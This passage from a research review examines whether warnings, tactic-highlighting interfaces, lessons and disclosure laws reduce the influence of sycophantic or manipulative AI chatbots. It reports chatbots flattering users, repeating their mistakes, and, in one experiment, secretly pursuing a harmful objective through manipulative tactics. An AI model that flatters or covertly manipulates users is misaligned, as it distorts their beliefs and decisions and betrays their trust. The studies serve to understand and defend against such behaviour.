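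This warning reduced the chatbot's influence without detectably lowering trust in generative AI, whereas the explicit labels in the label experiment lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence. The two measures of trust are different, however, because a person can come to distrust one chatbot in one conversation and think no worse of the technology.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers expressed their results. In points rather than percentages, the warning reduced attitude change by about 2 on a 100-point scale. If people's attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a Cohen's d of 0.08, about the same as the explicit labels' effect on feeling in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect an effect this small because they measured each person's attitudes before and after the conversation, which removes most of the variation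 between people. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people only afterwards, so their experiment was less able to detect a small effect. The labels may therefore have worked about as well as the warning in absolute terms.

### Warnings about opponents and about flatterers

Orchinik and Rand's chatbot, however, differed from a flattering one in an important way, because it argued against the participant's initial view, except with people near the middle of the scale, for whom its direction was random. Someone who reads that the chatbot may be manipulative, and then sees it attack her opinion, gains a reason to keep that opinion, which she probably wants to do anyway. A flattering chatbot takes her side, so to resist it she has to give up support for something she would like to believe.

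Earlier research gives some reason to expect that flattery is harder to discount than criticism. People held on to a retracted compliment about as firmly as observers did, but dropped retracted criticism more readily. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw bias mainly in chatbots that disagreed with them.

A warning can also make people resist correct information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. A short message saying the chatbot was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive. This suggests that such warnings make people more stubborn without making them better at judging what they hear. Stubbornness protects people from manipulative opponents, but it does little against flattery, which encourages them to keep the views they already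 have.

If this reading is right, Orchinik and Rand's warning would work less well against a chatbot that defended the participant's view. One experiment, as described by Ibrahim and colleagues, fits that prediction. In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot causes in political discussions. Both studies concern politics, so the difference between politics and personal conflicts can't explain why Orchinik and Rand's warning worked and these labels didn't. The wording of the warnings could still explain it, as could whether the chatbot argued for or against the participant's view.

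### Naming the tactic as it happens

Much more detailed warnings may do better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an interface that identified manipulative tactics in the chatbot's messages, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden incentive they might serve. The researchers designed the interface using a list of 17 tactics, including flattery. People who used it shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than people who didn't.

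Tags come closer to recognition than a banner does because they show the user which sentence is flattering. In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, one described feeling pushed without knowing how, which the tags then made clearer. Participants also easily ignored warnings. They rarely opened a detailed panel beside the chat, and they lost interest in the explanations when the manipulation was already obvious.

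But the interface revealed the chatbot's incentives as well as its tactics, so people may have resisted because they learned that it was working against them rather than because they noticed the flattery. An ordinary flattering chatbot has no harmful objective. If the café owner's chatbot tagged "a rare eye for the market" as flattery, she would learn only that the compliment was empty. Testing whether recognizing flattery is enough to make people resist it would require the same interface with a chatbot designed only to agree with users.

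### Lessons and practice

Another approach is to teach people about sycophancy before they need to recognize it. Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s, holds that people resist persuasion better after seeing a weakened form of it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos with weakened examples of manipulation, such as scapegoating. The paper argues that people should likewise experience the failures of AI systems instead of only reading about them.

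By this reasoning, the café owner would learn more from submitting a deliberately terrible plan and seeing the chatbot praise it than from reading a banner. The start-up founder on Reddit did something similar. But nobody appears to have compared the two methods for flattery. Inoculation also mostly aims to help people keep a belief when someone attacks it, whereas flattery encourages people to keep beliefs they may need to question.

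Lessons in resisting sycophancy have had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested one with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT‑4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the lesson and twice after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. Then 32 learned defences, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism and evidence, while the other 28 learned to write clearer requests.

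After the specific lesson, the chatbot was much less likely than in the other group to put a participant's wrong choices in exactly the same positions on its own list (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it repeated as many of the wrong choices as before, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate improvement. Both groups had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show how a lesson compares with none.

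In the survival task, the final ranking tended to be worse when the chatbot repeated more of a participant's errors. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that GPT‑4o may have repeated them simply because they were already in the conversation, without any praise or explicit agreement. If so, a user watching for flattery would have found nothing suspicious.

Research in education is mixed. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) states its finding in its title. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Neither result is specifically about flattery, and the two concern different outcomes, since a student can use a chatbot more thoughtfully and still accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

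### Why a warning might fail

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it made them feel. The labels did not reduce the feeling of being understood, which *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* had linked to several of sycophancy's effects. Other evidence counts against this explanation. In the earlier conflict experiments, a warm reply influenced people's judgments no more than a machine-like reply with the same message. In the voice conversations, sycophancy was associated with better feelings but not with a detectable change of opinion. Feeling understood may better explain why people return to a chatbot than why they believe it.

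A second suggestion is that people accept that the warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. If so, information about a person's own case should work better than a general warning. Smith and colleagues' large effect fits this, but Orchinik and Rand's specific warning, which told people exactly what their own chatbot was trying to do, hardly improved on the general one. People may find it easier to believe that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them than that it is wrong when it agrees with them.

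In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people who had seen the explicit labels trusted the chatbot's performance less and were less willing to return to it. These results don't support their suggestion that a warning might also give people a false sense that they understand the chatbot, and so make them rely on it more.

Users may also remember the chatbot's arguments after they have discounted the source. If it correctly reminds a man that his sister had cancelled on him twice before, he can distrust the chatbot and still remember the cancellations. In the debriefing experiments, people similarly kept believing an invented score partly because they had found their own reasons for it. This explanation fits the evidence that selected arguments influence conclusions more than praise does.

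This alone can't explain why a warning worked in Orchinik and Rand's study, where participants also heard arguments. But people treat welcome and unwelcome arguments differently. A warned listener may look for flaws in an argument against her view and find some, but she has little reason to look for them in an argument that supports it. On present evidence, this seems the most plausible explanation for the difference, although nobody has tested it directly.

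An experiment could test whether a warning reduces the influence of a chatbot that opposes the participant's view but not the influence of one that supports it. It would vary the chatbot's position and whether participants see a warning, measure their views before and after, and include a group that has no conversation. Giving some participants a list of the facts the chatbot left out would show whether the missing arguments matter more than the warning.

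### Automatic reactions and later tests

Ibrahim and colleagues cite Chan and Sengupta's leaflet experiments as a reason to expect that labels might fail, but in those experiments flattery mainly affected hurried ratings. The people who discussed their disputes had time to think. If the labels really had no effect, they failed to correct even people's considered judgments of their own conduct, which would be a stronger result than Chan and Sengupta's. It would also show that someone can think less of a flatterer without doubting the opinion he encouraged, a possibility that the experiments on motives for flattery between people left open.

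Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Orchinik and Rand used hurried ratings or a reaction-time test, and both teams took their last measurements straight after the conversation. Their results therefore don't show whether a favourable automatic reaction survives a warning, or how long a warning's benefit lasts. The warning halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's study, and a sleeper effect could undo some of that reduction within weeks, though this is less likely because participants read the warning first.

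Researchers could fill both gaps fairly cheaply by questioning the same people again a month later. They would remind half of them of the warning, then give half of each group only a few seconds to answer.

### What disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on the simplest kind of label. California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law signed in October 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise mistake it for a human. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it together with New York's Senate Bill S9051B, from the 2025–26 session, which concerns features of AI companions considered unsafe for minors. They describe disclosure that a chatbot is AI as the focus of recent proposals on the social use of AI.

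In their experiment, the equivalent banner had no detectable effect on trust, people's view of their own conduct or their willingness to make amends. This is unsurprising, since most participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine. Cheng and colleagues had also found that endorsement influenced people about as much when they believed it came from an AI as when they believed it came from a human.

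A disclosure law can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as stopping a company from passing off its chatbot as a person. The experiment also tested adults in a single conversation, whereas the laws focus particularly on minors and on companion chatbots that people may talk to every day. A teenager who thinks of a chatbot as a friend might respond better or worse than those adults to a reminder that it is AI.

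To address flattery, Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot. It could present several perspectives, or ask questions that help the user think through the situation before the chatbot takes a side.
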